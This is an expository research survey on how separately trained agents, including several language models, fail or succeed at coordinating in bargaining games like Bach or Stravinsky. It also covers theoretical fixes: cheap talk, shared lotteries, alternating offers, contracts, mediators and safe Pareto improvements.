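Separate training alone doesn't make bargaining problems harder. Suppose principals use ordinary selfish learning, and half of the training runs in Bach or Stravinsky settle on each option. Agents from different runs would match half the time and get half the available payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents from different runs would both defect and gain nothing. They would be perfectly compatible but still do worse, relative to what was possible, than the agents in the bargaining problem.

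Stastny and colleagues found the opposite ranking because they started with algorithms that already solved the enforcement problem. This is a reasonable way to study the problems that remain, but it resembles the selection effect in Fearon's negotiations, where bargaining stands out because cases with hopeless enforcement are never negotiated.

Bargaining problems are harder than single-outcome social dilemmas specifically for separately trained agents that can already sustain cooperation. For such agents, a standard prisoner's dilemma is easy as long as neither principal tries to extort more than an equal share. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, two principals can both want a fair result and still deploy agents that never choose the same option. Better enforcement would not help, because neither agent is tempted to break an agreement.

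## Do language-model agents fail in bargaining problems?

The agents in the 2021 experiments learned only from playing with their training partners. Language models are trained on text that includes discussions of games like Bach or Stravinsky and how people play them. This could help two models settle on the same option even if different companies built them.

### Learning to take turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. In their version of Bach or Stravinsky, when both players choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the models saw the results of all earlier rounds.

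People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternates between the two options, starting with the one that gives GPT-4 more points when both players choose it. GPT-4 chose that option every time, so the two matched in five of the ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35, while taking turns would have earned each of them 85. The match rate stayed at 50% when the researchers reordered or renamed the options. When they changed the payoffs to make the other option better for GPT-4, it chose that one every time.

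When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 got the pattern right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it only watched the game. Following the partner from round 5 would have earned it another 21 points. Giving up those points could not have made the partner concede, because the partner never reacted to anything. GPT-4 coordinated better, including with human players, when it had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

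This result is still in circulation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, although GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Akata and colleagues also found that the models scored higher in the prisoner's dilemma than in games like Bach or Stravinsky. GPT-4 scored 0.871 in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.798 in the family that includes Bach or Stravinsky. The score is a player's points divided by the most it could have earned with a partner that played entirely for its benefit. Perfect turn-taking in Bach or Stravinsky therefore scores only 0.85, while exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma scores 1. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. The scores show that GPT-4 was good at earning points for itself in the prisoner's dilemma, but they are weak evidence of which game makes cooperation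 harder.

### Copies with opposite favourites

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had four models each play ten rounds against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs. They ran each set-up ten times, in five languages. In the first round, copies of Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o tended to choose opposite options, while copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed more often. By the last round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Mistral Large still mismatched fairly often and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. The paper plots these trends without giving exact rates, and its list of model versions has "gpt-4" where the text has GPT-4o.

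One should expect first-round mismatches between two copies with opposite favourites. If each copy chooses its own favourite with the same probability q, they match with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. In the randomised equilibrium for these payoffs, q is 10/17 and the match rate is 48%.

To do better than one half in the first round, the copies need something that distinguishes them, such as the names "agent1" and "agent2", or something they both see, such as the order of the options. Later rounds are easier because one lucky match gives them a precedent to follow.

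The averages probably understate how well the models coordinate by default. Buscemi and colleagues told some agents to be cooperative and others to be selfish, and each model's average includes all of these pairings. Payoffs fell sharply when the agents were selfish.

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), the same team (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues) then compared games with and without a message from each agent before each round. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, again with ten repetitions of each set-up.

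Without messages, copies of GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination over ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and ended up less coordinated than without them. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them, but its total payoffs in Vietnamese were as high or higher with messages. The confidence intervals in this game were wide.

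The contrast with the prisoner's dilemma is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper states that messages consistently helped there, but its results are mixed. Llama 4 Maverick cooperated more with messages in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less in Vietnamese. GPT-4o cooperated slightly less with messages in all three languages. The results support only the narrower conclusion that one message per round didn't reliably help these two models in either game.

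### Twenty-five models, one average

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, of 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. Two of the games are ten-round versions of Bach or Stravinsky. In the first, the payoffs are (10, 7) if both players choose A and (7, 10) if both choose B. The second swaps these payoffs, so a general preference for option A favours a different player in each version. Affonso also replaced the option names with random pairs of letters and varied the order of the options.

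Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones such as GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played five games in each pairing, including against themselves. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, one game against each. In Bach or Stravinsky, these included always choosing A, always choosing B, and alternating. These games therefore repeat Akata and colleagues' test of turn-taking on much newer models, but they don't show how any two of the nine would play against each other.

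Affonso reports coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 across the 25 models and concludes that they converge on coordination. But each rate is an average over six games, and Affonso gives no separate figure for Bach or Stravinsky. The six also include two stag hunts, a game of choosing the most obvious option, and matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins by matching and the other by mismatching, so a match isn't a success for the pair.

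An average like this can hide complete failure to solve the bargaining problem. Suppose a model always matches in the two stag hunts and the game of obvious options, and matches half the time in matching pennies. If it did no better than the randomised equilibrium in both versions of Bach or Stravinsky, its average over the six games would be 0.74, near the middle of the reported range. If it always matched in those two games, its average would be 0.92, which no model reached.

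The models differed far more in social dilemmas. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, although these two faced different sets of opponents. Among the sixteen models that played each other, the highest rate was 56.8%, for Gemini 3 Flash. A principal who deploys a cooperative model can't count on it meeting another cooperative model. Stastny and colleagues found bargaining problems to be harder when the enforcement problem is solved, but it is far from solved for models like these.

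The comparison also includes a demand game, in which two players each name a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. In games between models, average demands ranged from about 32% to 51%. Two models at the bottom of this range would leave 36 tokens unclaimed, while two at the top would demand slightly more than 100 in total and get nothing. Most pairs of average demands are compatible, so these models may have lost more tokens by demanding too little than by demanding too much. But the averages don't show how much demands varied from game to game, and Affonso doesn't report how often players failed to agree. An equal split also satisfies all four welfare functions in this game, so the game is a fairly easy test of bargaining.

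### Twelve pairings and one favourite

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on mixed pairs. The study used Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024. Each of the 12 ordered pairings of different models played ten games of 50 rounds. In each round, both players chose Opera or Football. Matching on Opera gave player A 2 points and player B 1, and matching on Football gave the reverse.

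When the models had to answer with a single word, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, player A's preferred outcome, even though player B's instructions clearly showed that Football would give player B a higher payoff. This happened whichever model was player A. The partial exception was Qwen2.5-72B as player A with Qwen2.5-32B as player B.

The paper reports how far each pair's choices were from the nearest Nash equilibrium, but doesn't give match rates. If players A and B choose Opera in shares a and b of the rounds, their distance from an equilibrium with shares a* and b* is √[2(a − a*)² + 2(b − b*)²]. This measure ignores the order of play, so very different patterns can get the same score.

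| Pattern of play | Rounds matched | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Opera | 100% | 0 |
| Both alternate, in step | 100% | 0.33 |
| Both alternate, out of step | 0% | 0.33 |
| Each chooses its own favourite at random two thirds of the time | 44% | About 0 |
| Each always chooses its own favourite | 0% | 0.67 |

The distances therefore can't distinguish a pair that takes turns perfectly from one that never matches. They are more informative when we know a pair has settled on Opera, because the share of mismatched rounds then can't exceed the distance. The next table gives the average distances for single-word answers, with each model's games against itself on the diagonal.

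| Player A | Player B: Llama-3-8B | Player B: Llama-3-70B | Player B: Qwen2.5-32B | Player B: Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Ten of the 11 pairings that settled on Opera therefore matched in at least about 95% of rounds. The other, with Llama-3-70B as player A and Qwen2.5-32B as player B, matched in at least 82%. The three largest distances all occur when Qwen2.5-32B is player B, so this model seems less willing than the others to accept player A's favourite.

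Trained agents usually do worse with strangers than with their training partners, but Qwen2.5-32B did worst with itself. When the models always gave their most likely answer, two copies of Qwen2.5-32B alternated out of step and failed to coordinate in all 50 rounds. Two identical agents with the same history and mirrored payoffs can easily keep making the same mistake, whereas a different partner breaks the pattern. The paper's main text says that the copies still partly failed to coordinate when their answers included some randomness, but an appendix says that they coordinated.

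In the prisoner's dilemma, results for the same four models reversed the 2021 ranking. Llama-3-8B defected almost every time, and every pairing that included it ended in mutual defection. The three larger models cooperated with each other in every round. Mixing models therefore did serious harm in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one cooperative outcome, but very little in the bargaining problem. The models had a convention for choosing an option in Bach or Stravinsky, but in the prisoner's dilemma, knowing which action is cooperative doesn't help a model whose partner defects from the start.

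### Seat or label?

The convention could be "do what player A prefers" or "choose the first option". Opera was both player A's favourite and the option listed first, so both rules predict the same choices. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Listing Football first without changing the payoffs would separate them, because pairs would switch to Football only if they were choosing the first option.

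Other evidence is inconclusive. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option when Akata and colleagues shuffled the options, so it followed neither rule. Affonso randomised the labels, shuffled the order and swapped the payoffs, which could separate the effects for many newer models, but the published average combines all the versions. The underlying data are public, so another researcher could analyse the versions separately.

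The wording of the options may also matter. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" in the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rates of the three larger models fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. These models had been responding to the words at least as much as to the payoffs. The researchers didn't try the same replacement in Bach or Stravinsky, where "Opera" might carry a similar association.

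The models also had trouble with unfamiliar games. When each model played a copy of itself in 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium 42% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 17%, Llama-3-8B 8% and Llama-3-70B 0%. Only 12 of these games had two equilibria in which neither player randomises, so the percentages don't measure bargaining alone. But they suggest that success in the famous game depends partly on recognising it.

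All of these conventions are fragile outside a laboratory, where nobody writes the instructions for both sides. Suppose two companies each describe the same negotiation to their own agent, and each agent picks the first option on its list. The agents match only if both lists start with the same option. If each company lists two options in random order, that happens half the time, no better than if the agents chose at random. A rule based on seats has the same problem if each company calls its own agent "player A".

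### What the payoffs leave out

The main experiments in all five studies used symmetric versions of Bach or Stravinsky, in which taking turns satisfies every impartial principle. It is also efficient for both players to always choose Opera, but over 50 rounds this gives player A 100 points and player B 50, whereas taking turns would give each 75. A principal who cares about equality, or who represents player B, has good reason to object to a model that accepts half as much as its partner because of a name or a list.

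None of the studies gave two models conflicting principles of fairness. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told every model to maximise its own payoff, and Buscemi and colleagues told theirs to be cooperative or selfish. Most of the models' failures were therefore failures to settle a conflict of interest or to break a tie between identical agents, rather than disagreements about fairness like those in the 2021 experiments.

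High match rates in an asymmetric game wouldn't prove that models agree about fairness either. Two models that always choose the first option would get (4, 1) in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky if B were listed first and (2, 2) if S were. They would match every time without comparing the two outcomes. A useful test would give one model a utilitarian instruction and the other an egalitarian one, vary the order of the options separately for each, and swap the models' roles in the game. If the models still matched, the experimenter could see which one had departed from its instruction.

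One result suggests that such instructions may disrupt shared habits. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked the models to reason step by step before answering, player B began to push for the outcome it preferred, and most of the models coordinated less well. The average distance from equilibrium rose from 0.03 to 0.39 for two copies of Llama-3-8B, and it also rose for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Only Qwen2.5-32B improved, with its distance falling from 0.30 to 0.03.

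## Can communication, lotteries, contracts or conditional commitments settle the choice?

Sending one message per round helped the language models little in Buscemi and colleagues' tests. A platform where agents meet could offer other mechanisms, such as a rule about who speaks, a shared random number, a fixed sequence of offers, enforceable contracts or access to each other's code. All of these can help agents reach an efficient outcome in a bargaining problem, but which one they reach depends on details that somebody has to choose.

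### Talking before playing

Non-binding communication settles a bargaining problem more easily than a social dilemma. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a player whose announcement is believed has no reason to lie. If player 1 announces B and player 2 expects B, player 2 does best by choosing B, and player 1 then wants to choose B too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by promising to cooperate and then defecting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that non-binding talk can't resolve a social dilemma because defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

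Talk works best when only one player can speak. In a 1989 experiment by Russell Cooper and others, pairs playing a symmetric Battle of the Sexes coordinated in nearly every game when one player could announce a choice beforehand. Simultaneous messages from both players helped much less, since each could announce their own favourite. A one-way message gives the speaker the advantage, so in the asymmetric game the result is (4, 1) if player 1 speaks and (2, 2) if player 2 does. The players would disagree about who should speak.

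In Joseph Farrell's 1987 model of two-way talk, the players simultaneously announce an option each. If they announce the same option, they choose it. If not, they fall back on the game's randomised equilibrium, which has expected payoffs of (1.33, 0.67). In the equilibrium where they also randomise their announcements, each names its own favourite 80% of the time. They then choose the same option in 62% of games, compared with 44% without talk, and their expected payoffs rise to (1.87, 0.93).

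More rounds of announcements raise these payoffs towards (2, 1) but never above it, so the players still mismatch at least a third of the time. Player 1 would get 2 by accepting S, and player 2 would get 1 by accepting B. In Matthew Rabin's related model, players who know each other's strategies are guaranteed at least their payoff from the efficient outcome that is worst for them. But *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) notes that this guarantee disappears if the players can be wrong about each other.

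### Agreeing on the odds

A shared lottery can settle the symmetric game because, as Stastny and colleagues argue, a fair coin is the natural choice there. In the asymmetric game, the players must also agree on the odds, but each extra percentage point of probability on B raises player 1's expected payoff by 0.02 and lowers player 2's by 0.01.

The lottery makes disagreement less harmful. Suppose both agents see the same random number between 0 and 100. Player 1's agent chooses B when the number is below 80, and player 2's agent chooses B when it is below 50. They mismatch only when the number falls between 50 and 80, and their expected payoffs are (2.4, 0.9). Player 1 would get 3 if only its agent adopted the other's odds, and player 2 would get 1.2 if only its agent did. But the agents still do much better than if each insisted on its own favourite and they never matched.

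The players also need a convention for reading the lottery's random number. If one treats numbers below 50 as B and the other treats numbers above 50 as B, their choices never match. This is a pure coordination problem, because neither player cares which convention they use. The dispute over the odds is harder to resolve. The players could use a second lottery to choose between 80% and 50%, but they would then disagree about its odds.

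### Taking turns to make offers

A bargaining procedure specifies who can propose an agreement and when. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing how to divide one unit. A player who rejects an offer makes the next one a round later. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by d, a number between 0 and 1, and players who never agree get nothing.

Suppose both players are equally patient, and whoever makes an offer can secure a share x. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round, which is worth dx now. The current proposer therefore offers dx and keeps the rest:

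x = 1 − dx, so x = 1/(1 + d).

This is the only possible result if players never make threats they wouldn't carry out. Let M and m be the largest and smallest shares a proposer can get in such an equilibrium. A responder always accepts more than dM and never accepts less than dm, so m ≥ 1 − dM and M ≤ 1 − dm. Together, these conditions make M and m both equal to 1/(1 + d).

If both players have a discount factor of d = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%. The responder accepts immediately, so the players lose nothing to delay. Differences in patience can affect the split much more than proposing first does. If the first proposer has a discount factor of 0.98 and the responder has one of 0.96, the first proposer gets about 68%.

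The players in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky could use this procedure to agree on the odds of a shared lottery. Let player 1's offer give payoffs (x₁, x₂) and player 2's offer give (y₁, y₂). Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

x₂ = d · y₂ and y₁ = d · x₁.

Efficient payoffs also satisfy V₁ + 2V₂ = 6, so if d is at least one half, player 1 proposes 6/(1 + d) for itself and 3d/(1 + d) for player 2. The two players' offers have the same Nash product, because x₁x₂ and y₁y₂ both equal d · x₁y₂. As d approaches 1, the offers converge from opposite sides to (3, 1.5), the agreement with the largest Nash product.

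| Procedure | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 makes one final offer | 4 | 1 |
| Alternating offers, d = 0.9, player 1 starts | 3.16 | 1.42 |
| Alternating offers, d close to 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Alternating offers, d = 0.9, player 2 starts | 2.84 | 1.58 |
| Player 2 makes one final offer | 2 | 2 |

Each procedure selects an efficient outcome, but the outcomes span the whole range that the players were arguing about. Player 1 would prefer the procedure in the first row, and player 2 would prefer the one in the last. Alternating offers look fairer than a single final offer, but someone who rejects Nash's solution could also reject a procedure that leads to it.

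Rubinstein's result also assumes that both players will accept any offer they prefer to waiting. An agent trained to insist on the egalitarian outcome would refuse 1.5, and one trained to insist on the utilitarian outcome would refuse 3. These two could alternate offers forever without agreeing.

### When each side hides its value

Alternating offers lead to immediate agreement only because the players know each other's payoffs. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private values can make some waste unavoidable. In their setting, only the seller knows its cost, only the buyer knows its value, and either could be higher. No procedure can complete every worthwhile trade without outside money and still leave both sides willing to take part.

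A seller can gain by exaggerating its cost, and a buyer by understating its value. Charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value would make both honest, because neither side's report would affect its own price. But if the buyer values the product at 80 and it costs the seller 50, the buyer pays 50 and the seller receives 80, so somebody else must provide the missing 30. The theorem shows that no cleverer pricing rule can avoid such a deficit.

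Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best procedure without a subsidy, the players trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.25. They miss about 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so the players lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

Even two principals who agreed that an equal split was fair would face this loss if each agent could gain by misreporting its value. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky leaves out this source of failure because both players know the payoffs.

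### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile in four social dilemmas. They tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in all combinations and told each to maximise its own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a partner who could keep the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other.

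The table shows average scores in these games, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows average payoffs in a stag hunt, where the best possible payoff is 5.

| Mechanism | How it works | Social dilemmas | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 0.072 | 3.67 |
| Reputation, longer histories | Players also see how their partner's past partners behaved | 0.227 | 4.89 |
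| Reputation, short histories | Players see their new partner's recent games | 0.321 | 4.96 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 0.587 | 4.79 |
| Mediation | A third party acts for players who delegate to it | 0.695 | 4.71 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 | 4.33 |

In a simulation where more successful models became more common, repetition, mediation and contracts each led to a score of at least 0.99. Without a mechanism, the score fell to 0.021. These results are strong evidence that mechanisms can solve the enforcement problem for recent models.

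In the stag hunt, where nobody is tempted to abandon mutual cooperation, contracts were the least effective of the five mechanisms. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, caused most of the difference, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may have been too complicated for them. A mechanism's success against temptation therefore doesn't show how well it helps players choose an outcome. The stag hunt is an easier test than Bach or Stravinsky because its players agree on which outcome is best.

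### A theorem that covers every candidate

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that, with any of these mechanisms except reputation with short histories, players can get the payoffs from any combination of nonrandom actions that they all strictly prefer to one of the original game's Nash equilibria. For repetition and reputation, the players must also be likely enough to play again. The game with the mechanism has a subgame perfect equilibrium that gives these payoffs, meaning that no player would gain by departing from their plan at any point, even after someone else had departed from theirs.

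With a mediator, for example, the plan works as follows:

1. If everyone delegates, the mediator chooses the preferred actions for them.
2. If anyone refuses, it chooses the equilibrium actions for those who did delegate.
3. A player who refuses therefore gets no more than its payoff in the original equilibrium, so delegating is better.

A contract can achieve the same thing by requiring every player to pay a large sum to each player that does its part. If all players do their part, the payments cancel out. A player that doesn't still has to pay the others but may receive nothing from them.

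In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the randomised equilibrium gives payoffs of (4/3, 2/3). Both players strictly prefer either (4, 1) or (2, 2) to this, so the theorem applies to both outcomes, although they are already equilibria without any mechanism. If a mediator can toss a weighted coin, the theorem also applies to every mixture of the two, because each mixture gives player 1 at least 2 and player 2 at least 1. The mechanisms can therefore sustain the entire efficient frontier, but the theorem gives no reason to select one point on it.

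### How the experiment selected a contract

In the experiment, each participating model proposed a contract or a mediator's plan, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it, while each player could decide separately whether to delegate to a winning mediator.

Tewolde and colleagues considered showing the models all the proposals without holding a vote, but expected this to cause a severe coordination problem. Tewolde also cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the success of contracts and mediators may depend on the voting procedure.

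Under this procedure in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 could propose a mediator that always chooses B, and player 2 one that always chooses S. Each player would do best to vote only for its own proposal, because voting for both would let the other player's proposal win. The random tie-break would then select each proposal half the time, for expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). This is Nash's solution only because the researchers break ties with a fair coin. Breaking ties in favour of equality would give (2, 2).

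Players had an easier choice to vote on in the four social dilemmas, because universal cooperation gives all players the same payoff in each game and no outcome has a larger total. In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

Payoffs can be unequal even when their average is high. In the public goods game, every player gets 1 if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. With contracts, the models averaged 1.44, but Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.85, less than it would have received if nobody had cooperated. Claude's average varied widely between the three repetitions, so this is weak evidence about the model. But it shows why a principal can't judge from the average payoff of all players whether its own agent struck a good deal.

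### What side payments can settle

Contracts can narrow the dispute in Bach or Stravinsky if the players can transfer payoffs at a constant rate. Suppose player 1 promises to pay player 2 an amount t whenever both choose B. Matching on B then gives (4 − t, 1 + t), while matching on S still gives (2, 2). If t is between 1 and 2, both players prefer matching on B to matching on S.

A payment of 1.5 gives each player 2.5. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, this outcome is best under the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. It also satisfies the utilitarian rule, because its total of 5 is the largest possible. The payment therefore removes the conflict between welfare functions in the original game.

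The disagreement point is still open to dispute. If the players used their guaranteed averages, (4/3, 2/3), an equal division of the gains would give player 1 about 2.83 and player 2 about 2.17, which corresponds to a payment of 1.17. Selfish principals would still want different payments. Tewolde and colleagues also acknowledge that transfers often aren't possible, for example when a person is attached to an item that has little value to anyone else.

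### Making a clash less costly

Some commitments reduce the damage the disagreement causes without resolving it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who delegate a game to representatives and don't know how the representatives will play it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that makes no player worse off, however the representatives play.

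In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain. If both representatives send armies to demand it, the countries fight a war. The countries tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat conflicting demands as being as bad as war.

| Representatives' choices | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs without armies | Payoffs the representatives are told to use |
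|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only country 1 demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only country 2 demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have started a war, the countries now get (1, 1) instead of (−3, −3). If one would have given way, the result is unchanged. Neither country has to estimate how likely war was or agree on who deserves the desert.

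The argument needs several assumptions. The instructions must be visible and binding, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, a country could gain by sending its army against an unarmed neighbour. The representatives must play games with the same structure in the same way, and removing actions that are always worse must not change their behaviour. There must also be a less harmful way to clash. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky gives each player only two actions, and every mismatch gives both players 0, so the players would need to add such an option.

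Even then, they may have several improvements to choose from and prefer different ones. Replacing war with a lottery that usually gives the desert to country 1 would help both countries, but so would a lottery that favours country 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise this as a new selection problem.

### A guaranteed fallback

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer for principals who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Reading the code doesn't prevent failure by itself, because each principal might expect the other's program to give way to an unconditional demand, and so submit a program that makes one. The two demands then conflict, even though the conflict is predictable from the code.

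DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. The programs first work out what their original plans would produce. If the result is inefficient, each lists the improvements it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, the programs use a shared rule to select an outcome that is efficient among those on both lists. Otherwise, they carry out their original plans.

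Suppose that in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 insists on B and player 2 insists on S. Player 1's program could list outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 between 2 and 4. Player 2's program could list outcomes that give player 1 exactly 2 and player 2 between 1 and 2. The lists overlap at (2, 1), so the players lose a third of the available payoffs when they clash, instead of all of them.

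Under DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumptions, every principal is willing to accept such a fallback. Each then gets at least its worst payoff from any efficient outcome, and so does no worse than if it had given in completely. The assumptions are demanding:

- The principals know all the payoffs and submit their programs at the same time.
- The programs can read each other exactly, and can produce intermediate outcomes such as (2, 1).
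- Everyone uses the same rule to select from overlapping lists. Agreeing on this rule is a pure coordination problem, because the principals can adjust their lists to get the same results under any rule.
- The principals believe that nobody will respond to the offer of a fallback by bargaining harder.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Each player either insists on its favourite norm or accepts both. If two insisting players get (0, 0), a player facing an insistent partner does better by accepting both. If they get a fallback of (2, 1) instead, insisting pays the same as accepting both against an insistent partner, and more against one who accepts both, so a player has nothing to lose by insisting. If the fallback led both players to insist every time, they would always get (2, 1). Without the fallback, the randomised equilibrium pays more, (2.67, 1.33), because the risk of getting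 nothing leads players to accept both norms two thirds of the time.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé worked, treats this as an open problem in its agenda on safe Pareto improvements. It proposes offering the fallback only to a partner that would have made the same demands if there were no fallback. To check this, an agent would have to verify what its partner would have done in a situation that never arose. The agenda acknowledges that the published algorithm needs revision because it makes the offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The agenda also lists the timing of commitments as unresolved, since an agent that commits first may influence what the others do.

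Even under all the assumptions, the guarantee can't be raised. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in mixed-motive games, some beliefs lead players to settle for the fallback even if they can renegotiate repeatedly. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players could do better than (2, 1) by agreeing on any shared lottery that gives both B and S some chance, but they would still have to agree on the odds.
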